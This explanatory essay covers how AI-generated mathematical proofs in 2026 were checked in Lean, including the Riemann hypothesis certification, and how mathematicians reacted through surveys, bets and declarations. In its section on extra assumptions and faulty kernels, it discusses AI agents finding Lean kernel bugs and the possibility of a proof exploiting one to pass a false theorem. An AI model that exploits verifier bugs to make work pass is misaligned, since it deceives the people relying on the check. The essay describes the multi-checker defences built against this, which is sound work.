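The first line is the statement that for every natural number n, there is a number k such that n + n = 2 × k, which means that n + n is even. The second line is the proof, which gives n as the value of k and then shows that n + n = 2 × n. It does this by taking the library theorem `Nat.two_mul`, which states that 2 × n = n + n, and swapping the two sides with `symm`.

A small program called the kernel checks the proof. It confirms that n is a natural number and substitutes n for k, so the second part has to prove that n + n = 2 × n. It then works out what the second part does prove, finds the same equation and accepts the proof. If the author had offered n + 1 for k, the second part would have had to prove that n + n = 2 × (n + 1). The library theorem doesn't prove that, so the kernel would have rejected the proof. The library theorem rests on earlier theorems that went through the same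 check, and so on down to definitions and a few axioms.

Long proofs work the same way. Authors usually write them with short commands, which Lean expands into detailed steps like the ones above. An AI author may make mistakes, and the software that expands the commands may have bugs, but neither can make a false theorem pass as long as the kernel checks every detailed step correctly.

### Matching the formal statement to the conjecture

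Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a leading advocate of formal proof, set out four questions in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026): does the formal statement match the informal one, does the code compile, does it prove that statement, and does it rely on a bug in the kernel? Computers can do most of this checking, but people have to answer the first question. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* likewise says that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement the author meant.

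Buzzard gives an incorrect version of Fermat's last theorem that looks right. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and can be disproved in one line. A careless developer could therefore announce a computer-checked disproof of Fermat's last theorem that was valid for this version but didn't apply to the actual theorem, which excludes 0.

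A Lean expert would notice this mistake in a two-line statement, but some statements are much longer. Stating the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, takes more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib. When the company Axiom Math announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups in October, the statement relied on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification.

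He considers the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This makes sense for a classification, which says that a list is complete. If a definition on the list were wrong, the group it was meant to describe would be missing, so the statement would be false and no valid proof could exist. The argument fails for a mistake that makes a conjecture easier to prove, because a valid proof could still exist and wouldn't reveal the mistake.

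Written claims can fail to match what was formally proved, even when every proof is sound. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applied Buzzard's questions to the 26 Lean files behind the site's own pages. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but 13 statements on the pages claimed more than the files proved.

The Riemann hypothesis is one of the easier cases because Mathlib already defines the zeta function. Its two-line formal statement is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, then the real part of s is 1/2, unless s is 1 or a negative even number. The zeros at the negative even numbers are well understood. The zeta function has no ordinary value at 1, but Lean requires every function to return something for every input, so the statement excludes 1 too. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) reported on this work 16 months before the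 proof appeared, so nobody had adjusted the statement to suit the proof.

### Extra assumptions and faulty kernels

Lean lets anyone declare a new axiom. An author could declare the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and cite that axiom as its proof, and the code would compile. To catch this, a reader can have Lean list every axiom a theorem depends on. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three axioms, so any other axiom on the list is a reason to look closer. The first of the three treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. The second lets one choose an element from any nonempty collection, and the third lets equivalent objects count as equal.

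A bug in the kernel is harder to rule out. The worst case matters more than the average, as it did with the Go programs that attackers beat. Lean's manual therefore puts unreviewed AI-written proofs in the same category as deliberate attempts to deceive.

The concern became more pressing in August 2026, when Lean's developers published two reports on bugs in the kernel. De Moura (2026) writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents had become very effective at finding such bugs. However, Breitner (2026) says in *Riemann con leche* that he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug without being asked.

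The usual defence is to run the proof through several checkers written by different programmers. If each of three checkers accepted one false proof in 1,000, and their errors were unrelated, all three would accept only one in a billion. Their errors are not completely unrelated, because all the checkers implement the same logic.

Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, addressed part of this with a checker named con-leche. Anthropic's Claude wrote it under his close supervision, together with a formal proof that con-leche can't accept a false theorem. That proof assumes set theory is consistent, and it was checked by Lean's official kernel, so the argument still relies partly on the kernel. Compiler bugs could also undermine con-leche, so Breitner had AI translate it into another programming language. The translation is called con-ron.

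### The four colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture

Since 1976, mathematicians had argued about proofs that nobody could read in full. That year, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved the four colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. They listed more than a thousand patterns of regions and showed that a smallest counterexample would have to contain at least one of them. They then showed that none of the patterns can appear in a smallest counterexample, so no counterexample exists. This second step took about 1,200 hours of computer time.

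The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that the proof was not surveyable, meaning that no mathematician could check all of it by reading. Mathematicians who accepted it were trusting a machine, much as scientists trust an experiment, and he concluded that they had changed what they meant by a proof. Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying is how people check whether an argument is a proof, not part of what makes it a proof. If Teller was right, the computer gave mathematicians a new way to check proofs but did not change what counts as one.

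Later events supported the use of a computer. The most serious error anyone found was in the part Appel and Haken had worked out by hand, and they published a corrected version in 1989. Another team produced a simpler proof in 1997, again with a computer, and Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof in 2005. Buzzard told Live Science that people were very upset in 1976, but the theorem is now in textbooks.

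The Kepler conjecture, from 1611, is that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more than π/√18 of space, or about 74%, the share filled by a grocer's stack of oranges. In 1998 Thomas Hales, with help from Samuel Ferguson, completed a proof of about 300 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to a panel of twelve referees. After four years the head of the panel reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations. Hales responded by starting a project to write a formal proof, which he and about twenty collaborators finished in August 2014.

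One formal proof came 29 years after the original proof, and the other came 16 years after. For both, people had designed the argument and could explain its plan, even though they couldn't check every case by hand. Some of the 2026 proofs had a formal version from the start but no one who could explain them.

### The October results

According to Buzzard, about 45% of the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October came with some Lean code. Leech and colleagues put the share with a complete formal proof at 42%. Buzzard counted 290 theorems with Lean code and found that in about 38, or 13%, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper, for example, announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary from the middle of the paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem.

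According to Leech and colleagues, nobody had confirmed by 10 October that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later Buzzard wrote that people had still not answered all four of his questions for many of the papers, though he had no reason to expect any of them to fail. The result on the zeros of the zeta function is among the safest. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function, and someone outside OpenAI has repeated the check.

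The papers without formal proofs depend on human readers. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that the company took down three papers within 24 hours because of a sign error. None of the three had Lean code. By 10 October another 14 proofs had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. The withdrawals and repairs affected about 2.4% of the papers. The true share with errors is probably higher, since specialists had little time in four days to read even a few of the papers carefully.

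### The reception of the Unique Games proof

The computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games conjecture in 2002. It concerns puzzles with many constraints, each linking two unknowns so that the value of one determines the value of the other. Khot conjectured that even when some solution satisfies almost all the constraints, finding one that satisfies more than a tiny fraction can be extremely hard. Many results about the limits of approximate computing depend on this conjecture.

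Rumours of an AI proof reached Dor Minzer, a leading specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, on 11 September. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof, Researchers Raced* (2026) describes how three computer scientists then rushed to publish a milestone result of their own.

OpenAI's proof came out on 6 October with a Lean certificate, a formal version that Lean's kernel accepts. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for much of her career, started reading the paper that evening. Her husband, Aaronson, published her messages about it. She found the paper so badly written that she thought nobody could read it without help from AI. It relied on earlier work without explaining how that work could apply despite known impossibility results, and many of its citations were irrelevant or confusing. She asked OpenAI's model Astra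 what one component of the proof was supposed to guarantee, and it assembled the answer from claims scattered through the paper.

Moshkovitz was one of the people best prepared to follow the argument, yet she could not see how the proof worked, even though she knew from the certificate that the theorem was true. These were her first impressions, and she might have found the argument clearer after a month.

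Her complaints also give some evidence that the proof is original. Earlier work in the field had used the long code and the short code, and the proof uses neither. It builds a new code by a recursive construction that she called "some alien craziness". She suspects that there is a more natural proof, based on a different code. If someone finds it, the AI's main contribution may be having shown that the conjecture is true, which many of her colleagues had doubted.

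### Certifying the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes two proofs of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared on 20 November. One was a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo in ordinary mathematical prose. Readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. The other, by Alpöge and Claude, consisted of 175,187 files of Lean code with no readable paper.

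Andrew Sutherland of MIT started checking the code the same day. By that evening he had recorded, in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland 2026), that every file compiled and that the theorem depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. His copy of Mathlib matched the official one byte for byte, which ruled out a doctored definition of the zeta function. The checker con-leche took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads to check the entire proof, which had taken months to find.

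Some runs failed at first, but never because the checker had found an error. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean declined the proof because they didn't support one kind of definition in it, but a newer con-leche accepted it. A third checker, lean4lean, hit its time limit on five files and passed them once Sutherland raised the limit.

On 21 November the maintainers of Lean and its library certified the proof. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) answers Buzzard's four questions in turn.

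| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the hypothesis? | It is Mathlib's own statement, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two independent tools compared the theorem with a separate file containing only the statement, and found them identical |
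| Does it exploit a bug in the kernel? | The official kernel and several independent checkers accepted it |

Lean's official kernel and two separately written checkers, nanoda and con-leche, accepted the proof. Claude helped produce both the proof and con-leche, so a sceptic might not count con-leche as independent, but the verdict doesn't depend on it.

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines. It is more than 200 times shorter than the original, but would still fill about 1,500 pages at 50 lines a page. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein had already checked the long version at the University of Waterloo. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he reports that all six kernels he used accepted the short version as well, and that it proves exactly the same statements.

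### Understanding a certified proof

A certificate is excellent evidence that a theorem is true, but hardly anyone had doubted the Riemann hypothesis. Pagel notes that computers had already confirmed it for the first 12 trillion relevant cases. Mathematicians hoped that a proof would show why it is true and supply methods they could use elsewhere, which requires someone to understand the argument.

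Pagel writes that no human has read the 17 million lines, and Alpöge estimated that a readable version would be more than 250,000 pages long. Reading it would take about 20 years at 50 pages every working day. Tao had warned earlier in the year that proofs could arrive faster than people can absorb them. Torres reports that Tao places this proof at the far end of a range from proofs people can read to proofs that exist only in Lean.

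Buzzard is less troubled by proofs that nobody fully understands. He told Live Science that some papers have 20 authors, each of whom understands only one part, and said "that's fine". But in such a paper somebody understands each part and can answer questions about it, whereas nobody could do so for large parts of the Riemann proof when it came out.

A formal check also doesn't establish whether a proof is original or useful. Leech and colleagues judge these separately for the October result on the zeta function. They record that it has a formal proof and has led to further work, but they doubt how original it is and see no practical use. Of these judgements, only the one about formal proof comes from Lean. A certificate doesn't show who found a proof either, so it can't settle how much of the Riemann proof was Alpöge's work and how much was Claude's.

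Mathematicians can build on a theorem without understanding its proof. For a century they had proved results that assume the Riemann hypothesis, and all of these became unconditional once it was proved. A follow-up paper to October's zeta result appeared soon after the release. The number of papers that use an AI system's theorem is therefore poor evidence that anyone has understood the proof.

A proof may remain hard to understand even decades after it is published. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that students at the California Institute of Technology planned a contest in November to find new proofs of old results, and began listing proofs that are long and hard to follow. One is Walter Feit and John Thompson's proof that every finite group with an odd number of elements is solvable, meaning that it can be built up from simple commutative pieces. The proof fills an entire 1963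 issue of the *Pacific Journal of Mathematics*. Gonthier's team finished a formal version in 2012, which made the proof certain, but 14 years later it was still on a list of proofs that need replacing.

Specialists quickly understood some of 2026's shorter AI results, including the unit distance disproof and the Jacobian counterexample. They have made fast but partial progress in understanding the Riemann proof. By 22 November Rubinstein had written a 265-page guide to it with Claude, Codex and Google's Gemini, in the style of ordinary number theory. The guide deduces the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and two further estimates, then reduces the inequality to 13 numbered hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. The Lean code proves the theorem regardless, but a reader of the guide must still take the hardest parts on trust. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved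 the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) expects that extracting the ideas will take years.

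## What mathematicians said, predicted and bet

No program can verify that AI systems are better than mathematicians in the way that Lean can verify a proof, so many people rely on what mathematicians say. The value of an opinion as evidence depends on who gave it, what they had seen and what they stood to gain or lose. It also depends on when they gave it, because several opinions from 2026 were outdated within months.

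### Interviews at the July congress

The International Congress of Mathematicians met in Philadelphia in late July, after AI had disproved the unit distance and Jacobian conjectures but before OpenAI announced ten more results. A reporter from Understanding AI spoke there to more than 20 mathematicians, from prominent professors to incoming graduate students. Many were optimistic about their own work, at least for the near future, and a fair number had found AI helpful in limited ways. The heaviest AI user the reporter met was Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student at Brandeis University. He pays $200 a month for Codex, but he chooses the approach himself and has Codex fill in the details.

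Jacob Tsimerman, a new Fields medallist, was confident that "very shortly AI will become robustly superhuman at what professional mathematicians currently do". But Yu Deng of the University of Chicago, another new medallist, predicted that AI would help mathematicians instead of replacing them.

Both claims could be true as worded. Tsimerman was talking about what professionals do now, and Deng expects them to move on to something else. They disagree about whether anything will be left to move on to. Deng expects people to supply new theories, while Tsimerman doubts that AI will stay bad at theory-building. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI said the evidence so far fitted either outcome. He also thought mathematicians tended to comment on what AI can do today without asking where the trend leads.

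Tsimerman, who described himself as a problem-solver, had already explained his view in an exchange with Litt on X. He expected that within a few years people would be unable to compete with AI at solving problems, and added that even theory-builders have to solve some. If he is right that theory-builders need to solve problems, Deng's division of labour may be hard to maintain, because solving problems is one way to find out whether a theory works.

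One case from the spring supports Deng. In *Live from ICM 2026* (2026), a Quanta Magazine panel recorded at the congress, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that about a week after the unit distance disproof, people had used ideas from it to settle an unrelated question, the sum-product problem.

The interviews show which arguments mathematicians were making in July, but not how many accepted each one. The reporter chose whom to approach, and the phrases "many" and "a fair number" can't be turned into percentages.

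### Reactions to the October release

*100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a post on the blog Proofs and Prompts, collected mathematicians' comments on OpenAI's October release. The blog's hosts published the first comments on 8 October, two days after the release, and invited people to email more. They wanted a snapshot of the community's "gut feeling". The post names each commenter but doesn't give their affiliation or career stage.

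Some contributors were astonished. Tim Santens had thought of the result on the zeros of the zeta function as "complete science fiction". Xiaolei Wu looked through the section on group theory and found almost all the major open problems in the field, about a year earlier than expected. Roman Sauer recognised one of his own favourite tricks in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems, and called the solutions "deeply creative".

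Others wrote mainly about the consequences. Nicholas Williams pointed out that mathematicians also have to work out what the good conjectures are, but felt that the era in which the ability to solve problems set them apart was ending. Henry Bradford worried that bright young people would no longer have enough reason to spend years learning the craft. Henry Wilton, who cared about at least 13 of the problems, accused OpenAI of washing away the community's structures for financial gain.

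This was not a survey, because contributors volunteered, they answered no common question, and nobody knows how many people saw the invitation and didn't respond. Counts of how many were stunned or unimpressed would mostly reflect who chose to write to the blog.

The comments are more useful as statements by specialists about their own fields. Wu had tried many times to settle one of the problems with ChatGPT, so at least one expert using a public model had failed to solve it. Sauer's comment is an example of what Bessis calls the Overhang, since the model had connected a mathematician's known technique to problems where that mathematician had not used it. Two days was too short to check the proofs, and Wilton said he had not yet looked at any of them in detail, so the reactions are better evidence that the problems mattered than that the solutions were good.

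In *Following the “mathocalypse,” mathematicians consider the future*, Chu (2026) reports that Bryna Kra of Northwestern University told an audience at MIT on 16 November that mathematics had changed more in two months than in the previous 100 years. Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis four days later.

### A survey of young mathematicians

Three mathematicians at MIT surveyed graduate students and postdocs about AI in mathematics (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026, *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*). Between 17 September and 8 October, 268 people at nearly 60 institutions responded. About 85% were graduate students, and most were in the US. The organisers asked colleagues elsewhere to forward the form to their departments, and it also spread by word of mouth and through group chats.

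Of the survey respondents who answered the question, 69.9% said they had become less likely over the previous couple of months to stay in academic mathematics. *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) gives further figures from the survey.

| Question | Negative answer | Positive answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics | Lower: about 70% | Higher: 9% |
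| Getting a tenure-track job | Harder: 76% | Easier: 7% |
| Motivation to do research | Lower: 77% | Higher: 10% |
| Using AI for research | Dislike it: 55% | Like it: 31% |

Brandenberger and colleagues warn that this was an informal temperature check and that their own views may have affected the questions and the choice of whom to contact. Nobody knows how many people received the form. Suppose it reached 2,000 people, of whom about 186 said they were less likely to stay and 80 did not. The true share would be 9% if none of the other 1,734 felt less likely to stay, and 96% if all of them did. Neither extreme is plausible, but the true share can't be determined from the survey.

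The questions in the table are about careers and feelings, so answers to them are poor evidence of what AI can do. Someone can lose motivation because of a machine that is still worse than they are. The written answers contain more direct evidence. One respondent described a visiting student who heard about a laboratory's unfinished work and sent its head an AI-generated proof of one of the problems. Another suspected that AI could solve whole research problems but had avoided asking it to.

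The survey also closed just after the October release, and almost all the answers came in before it. On 24 October Mark Hagen of the University of Bristol published a questionnaire with open-ended questions, including some about respondents' jobs and finances. Hagen (2026) says in *Informal questionnaire for researchers* that the questionnaire is not a rigorous survey. An anonymous commenter there asked for real data and said they were confused about what people thought "beyond the few who are vocal about their opinions".

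theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, posted the rules for a poll from November. Participants must have published an article in a mathematics journal in the past five years, and they rate statements anonymously. They see how others voted only after answering, which makes it harder to copy the majority. The publication requirement keeps out impostors, but it also excludes recent graduates whose first paper is still under review, and young mathematicians tend to be the most anxious.

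### Litt's bet

In March 2025, Litt was mocking inflated predictions about AI on X when Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Mechanize, which makes training environments for AI, proposed a bet. *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu 2025) sets out the terms. By March 2030, the best AI models would have to be able to write number theory papers as good as those the *Annals of Mathematics* was publishing in 2025, without detailed mathematical guidance and for no more than $100,000 in computing per paper. Litt would judge the outcome.

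According to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*, Besiroglu staked $250 and Litt three times as much. If p is the probability that AI succeeds, Litt's expected gain in dollars is

250(1 − p) − 750p

which is positive only if p is below 1/4. By taking the bet, Litt implied that the chance was less than 25%, and Besiroglu implied that it was more.

Litt changed his mind before the famous results of the summer. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) says he is generally seen as a sceptic, but quotes him writing in February 2026 that he now expected to lose. He told Howlett that the First Proof results that month were also better than he had expected. In April, traders on the prediction market Manifold still gave AI only a 63% chance, although the judge had already said which way he expected to rule.

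Litt conceded the bet in early August 2026, after OpenAI's ten results and more than three years before the deadline, although AI had not yet written the kind of paper the bet required. "It still has not happened, but I expect it will happen very soon," he told Be Giant. His concession shows that a well-informed sceptic had become almost certain it would happen.

He explained that he was wrong because he had assumed a model able to write one *Annals* paper would work much as people do, and so could write any of them. Instead, the models did excellent work on "a fairly small sliver of what mathematicians do". He thought they still lacked many human skills but made up for this with superhuman abilities, such as knowing far more than any person. Anyone who had tried to predict the models' success by checking off human skills one at a time would have made the same mistake.

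The October release contained stronger candidates. The result on the zeros of the zeta function is in number theory, and Santens's astonishment suggests it was good enough. But it did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure and may have cost more than $100,000. Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not count as autonomous, because Alpöge guided the approach.

### Other forecasts

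Litt had been doubtful about the Riemann hypothesis as well. In July 2025, after AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad, he asked whether an AI proof of the hypothesis was clearly on the horizon and answered "Obviously not" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The proof came 16 months later, but he was judging what the Olympiad result justified believing, and he may well have been right about that. He also said that some of the obstacles he listed, such as long-term planning, might soon be overcome. Early in 2026 he told Epoch AI that the open problems AI had solved were about as hard as a low- or mid-tier Olympiad problem. By the end of May, the unit distance disproof had made that assessment out of date.

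Kontorovich told the congress panel he had predicted that no AI system would win a gold medal at the 2026 Olympiad, because developers would no longer bother to compete. He was right that the problems were no longer too hard for AI, but Huawei and Xiaohongshu still chose to compete, and both announced perfect scores.

In an August essay, Bruce Schneier and a co-author judged AI models "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". They accepted that the models were producing stunning results at the level of PhD researchers, but ranked them lower mainly because none had developed a substantial new conceptual framework to solve a problem. They expected AI to do so eventually, and guessed "sooner rather than later".

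After September's Navier–Stokes solution and the October release, "nowhere near" was no longer a fair description of AI's problem-solving, even if it was still fair for theory-building. The essay had ranked AI against mathematicians without naming a task, so its weakest comparison undermined a narrower argument that might still be sound.

A forecast can be hard to score even when its author tries to be exact. Manifold's *Will AI be better every human at proving Math theorems* is a market on whether, by the end of 2030, a public AI system will be more likely than a mathematician working without AI to solve a typical open conjecture within a fixed time. In April 2026 its 12 traders put the chance at 18%. The answer depends heavily on the time allowed. Almost nobody could solve a typical open conjecture in a day, whereas GPT-6 Astra has already solved two of Bloom's selected Erdős problems on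 a small budget. AI may therefore already have passed the test if the limit is short, though the mathematician might still do better over ten years.

These failed forecasts mostly underestimated AI, but they don't show that experts always do, because people remember and quote the forecasts that turned out wrong. Tsimerman's "very shortly" gives no date, so nobody can show that it was wrong.

### The dispute over moved goalposts

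Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, complains of a "neverending shell game" in which AI does something dramatic, and people who had denied it was possible then say that nobody ever denied it and name something else as the real test. Tsimerman made a similar complaint at the congress about mathematicians who say AI will never build theories. Aaronson asks whether, if he had seen the recent news twenty years ago, he would have agreed that it looked like the start of a technological singularity, in which AI transforms the world at a runaway pace. He says he would have, and that he can't take that answer back.

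Bessis's reply that problems were only ever a proxy for understanding is common. Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, told the July panel that mathematicians had always valued human understanding and that AI was forcing them to examine their proxies. In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Collas (2026) calls theorems the "residue" of the work. Litt thinks mathematicians' unease about theorem-proving machines suggests that counting theorems was at best an incomplete measure of what they cared about.

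Neither side can settle this by talking about mathematicians as a group. One mathematician might say that AI will never solve research problems, and another that solving them is not the point. Once AI solves one, the group will seem to have changed its mind, even though the second mathematician's view has stayed the same.

A fairer test is whether each person stated their criterion before the result and would have accepted it then as enough to establish the claim. The second condition is needed because people often name a famous problem just to illustrate how far AI has to go. Litt's bet meets both conditions, because he agreed to the terms in advance and then paid.

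Aaronson recalls that twenty years ago he and even his most sceptical colleagues would have said that the time to panic was when AI solved major mathematical problems, including Millennium problems. He clearly accepts this criterion as binding on himself, but he recalled it in 2026, so it passes the first question only if one trusts his memory. It was a criterion for taking the dangers of AI seriously. Someone who agreed to it in 2006 and is now unconcerned by the Navier–Stokes result has moved the goalposts, but it is consistent to accept the criterion and still say that the result doesn't make AI better at the whole of mathematics, since the criterion didn't cover that.

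Schneier and his co-author set the standard of a new conceptual framework in August 2026. That was too late for the unit distance and Jacobian results, though Thurston had made a related argument in 1994, but it was before the results of October and November. They didn't say what counts as a framework, so it is unclear which results they would accept. OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games conjecture builds a new kind of code, which Moshkovitz found alien. One reader could call that a framework and another a clever construction. Anyone who wants to apply this standard to future systems should describe in advance a result that would meet it.

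### Interests and blind spots

A statement is evidence for a claim to the extent that the speaker would be less likely to make it if the claim were false. The strength of the evidence is

P(statement, if the claim is true) / P(statement, if the claim is false)

An admission deserves more weight when it goes against the speaker's interests. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an employee of an AI company has a 90% chance of predicting superhuman AI if it is coming and a 60% chance if it isn't. Hearing the prediction should multiply one's odds that it is coming by only 1.5. If a sceptic has a 50% chance of conceding a bet if it is coming and a 5% chance if it isn't, the concession should multiply those odds by 10.

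Tsimerman has interests on both sides. On 23 July, the day he received the Fields Medal, he announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. Quanta Magazine (2026) had just profiled him as one of the most talented problem-solvers of his generation, so he was also predicting that machines would overtake him at his greatest skill. The job may have shaped his view or followed from it. He had made much the same argument to Litt before he announced the move.

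Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote in September that the Fields medallists' objections to AI "will not age well". He argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that mathematicians have repeatedly changed what they accept as understanding, for example when computers began to help with proofs. His confidence is weak evidence because he works for an AI company, though that doesn't make his argument wrong. The medallists' declaration, which Tao (2026) published in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, criticises AI companies but accepts, against the medallists' own interest, that models can solve major outstanding problems.

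Companies can also influence people they don't employ. Litt, Tsimerman and Gowers were among the nine mathematicians who wrote the companion paper to OpenAI's May disproof. In August, about 40 leading mathematicians met off the record at OpenAI's offices. Of the young researchers in the MIT survey who used a subscription, 12% had free access from an AI company. Access makes people better informed and may make them reluctant to offend the provider, but it doesn't seem to have silenced these mathematicians. The companion paper by Alon and colleagues includes Wood's view that the right experts could have found the counterexample themselves. After the August meeting, Litt told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that human expertise in mathematics might be lost completely.

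Mathematicians outside the companies have a reason to play down AI's abilities, because calling it superhuman may help the case for cutting their profession's funding. Vakil fears that politicians will use AI as a pretext for cutting research funding and graduate programmes. A White House report has already used AI in mathematics as a case study while arguing for moving money away from "legacy" research institutions. Tenured professors can also speculate more comfortably than graduate students, who will need jobs.

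A separate problem is that even an honest mathematician knows only part of the subject. Wu had the expertise to say that the group theory problems were important, but not to say whether the analysis problems were. Tsimerman has firsthand knowledge of problem-solving, the activity AI has mastered fastest. Someone who mostly invents definitions might have found the same year less alarming.

### Go players as a precedent

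Mathematicians in 2026 had the same difficulty judging AI that Go professionals had ten years earlier, when Lee Sedol judged AlphaGo by an out-of-date version. Wu guessed that his attempts with ChatGPT had failed because he lacked the newest model or enough computing power. Experts who judge AI by the systems they can use will tend to underestimate systems that developers have not yet released.

Go players also had advantages that mathematicians lack. They could play the programs themselves, and the rules determined who had won. Nobody could dismiss a defeat by arguing that capturing territory was only a proxy for the real goal. Tournament organisers can still keep computers away from the board, so people can compete with each other much as before, but a hiring committee reading a mathematician's papers can't tell how much of the work AI did.

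Professionals later accepted the programs, but their acceptance was not a reliable guide to what the programs could do either, because no professional had noticed the weakness that let Pelrine, an amateur, beat KataGo.

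## Declarations, prizes and rules for credit

In 2026, thousands of mathematicians signed declarations about AI, some founded an association to oppose AI companies, and others formed a group to advise them. The signatures are weak evidence of what AI can do, because people may sign a declaration for its demands while doubting its description of AI. But drafters who want thousands of signatures have reason to leave out divisive claims, so the wording is a fair guide to what mathematicians no longer disputed.

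### The Leiden Declaration

In September 2025 about 60 people, including mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers and historians, met at Leiden University in the Netherlands. A working group of 16 then spent eight months working on the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), which came out on 2 June. Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist in the group, told Scientific American that he had perhaps never seen so much debate over such a short text. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration.

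Nearly every newspaper article about the declaration mentioned OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, which the company had announced in May. The newsletter post *"there's this like massive exogenous force" haunting mathematics* points out that the two events were independent, although casual readers probably took the declaration as a reply to the announcement.

The working group concedes little about AI's abilities. The first threat on its list is that AI produces plausible arguments that may be wrong and are hard to tell from real proofs. Under the heading "Don't believe the hype", the group advises governments to consult experts, because companies have a strong commercial incentive to overstate what their products can do. It also objects to companies treating specific mathematical tasks as measures of general reasoning. These criticisms are compatible with AI being able to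 prove theorems.

Its recommendations are mostly about conduct. Mathematicians should disclose the tools they use, take responsibility for correctness and look for the human work behind an AI's result. Results should still go through peer review, and nobody should train AI on an author's work without consent. Credit should "continue to belong to humans", not to automated systems.

Timothy Gowers attended the Leiden meeting and was glad the declaration existed, but did not sign it. In *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, written in July, he says that unreliable arguments already seemed less of a problem than they had ten months earlier. The best models made fewer things up, and he had just used an AI system to translate a complicated paper into Lean without needing to know any Lean.

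His main doubt was about credit. He imagined an AI that reads the literature, solves problems it finds there, writes formal proofs and explains them well. No human could take credit or responsibility for the results, but he did not see why that should make them undesirable. He noted that most stars are not named after astronomers, and suggested that people might get used to theorems without owners too. In his view, no human deserves credit for the unit distance solution itself. If one person got a model to solve a famous problem with a single prompt and another worked out how to explain the solution, he would give most of the credit to the second person.

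Gowers was more worried about losing mathematical culture. He feared that if people stop spending years becoming experts, the literature could grow enormously with nobody left who understands it. He also went much further than the declaration on AI's abilities, expecting AI to eventually overtake people in every part of mathematics, including building theories, possibly within two or three years.

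In *The Leiden Declaration*, Bachman likewise objects that attempts to preserve a culture unchanged through a technological shift usually fail. He would rather mathematicians develop new ways to recognise human contributions and to evaluate correct, important results that people can't fully comprehend.

### The Fields medallists' statement

On 11 September, three days after OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution, 25 Fields medallists issued their own declaration. Tao, one of the 25, said it came out of a week of discussions and regretted that there had been no time for the kind of consultation that preceded the Leiden text. Another of the medallists, Martin Hairer (2026), wrote in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed the medallists' declaration by 22 September.

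The medallists open by granting that AI models can solve major outstanding problems in many fields. They object to companies using mathematical problems as a benchmark, which they call harmful to mathematics. They do not raise the Leiden group's first worry, about proofs that look right but aren't.

The medallists argue that a famous problem used to serve as a landmark, because anyone who solved one had almost certainly found new ideas. Other mathematicians would then spend years discussing and simplifying the solution until students could learn it from a textbook. AI can now produce a solution without any of this happening. The medallists also complain that companies rush to announce results before anyone has written them up properly or cited the earlier work they depend on.

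If the medallists are right, open problems have become a worse test of general mathematical ability, much as Bessis argued. Solving them is then weaker evidence that AI is superior across the whole of mathematics, but this does not weaken the claim that AI is superhuman at solving some of them, which the medallists come close to making themselves.

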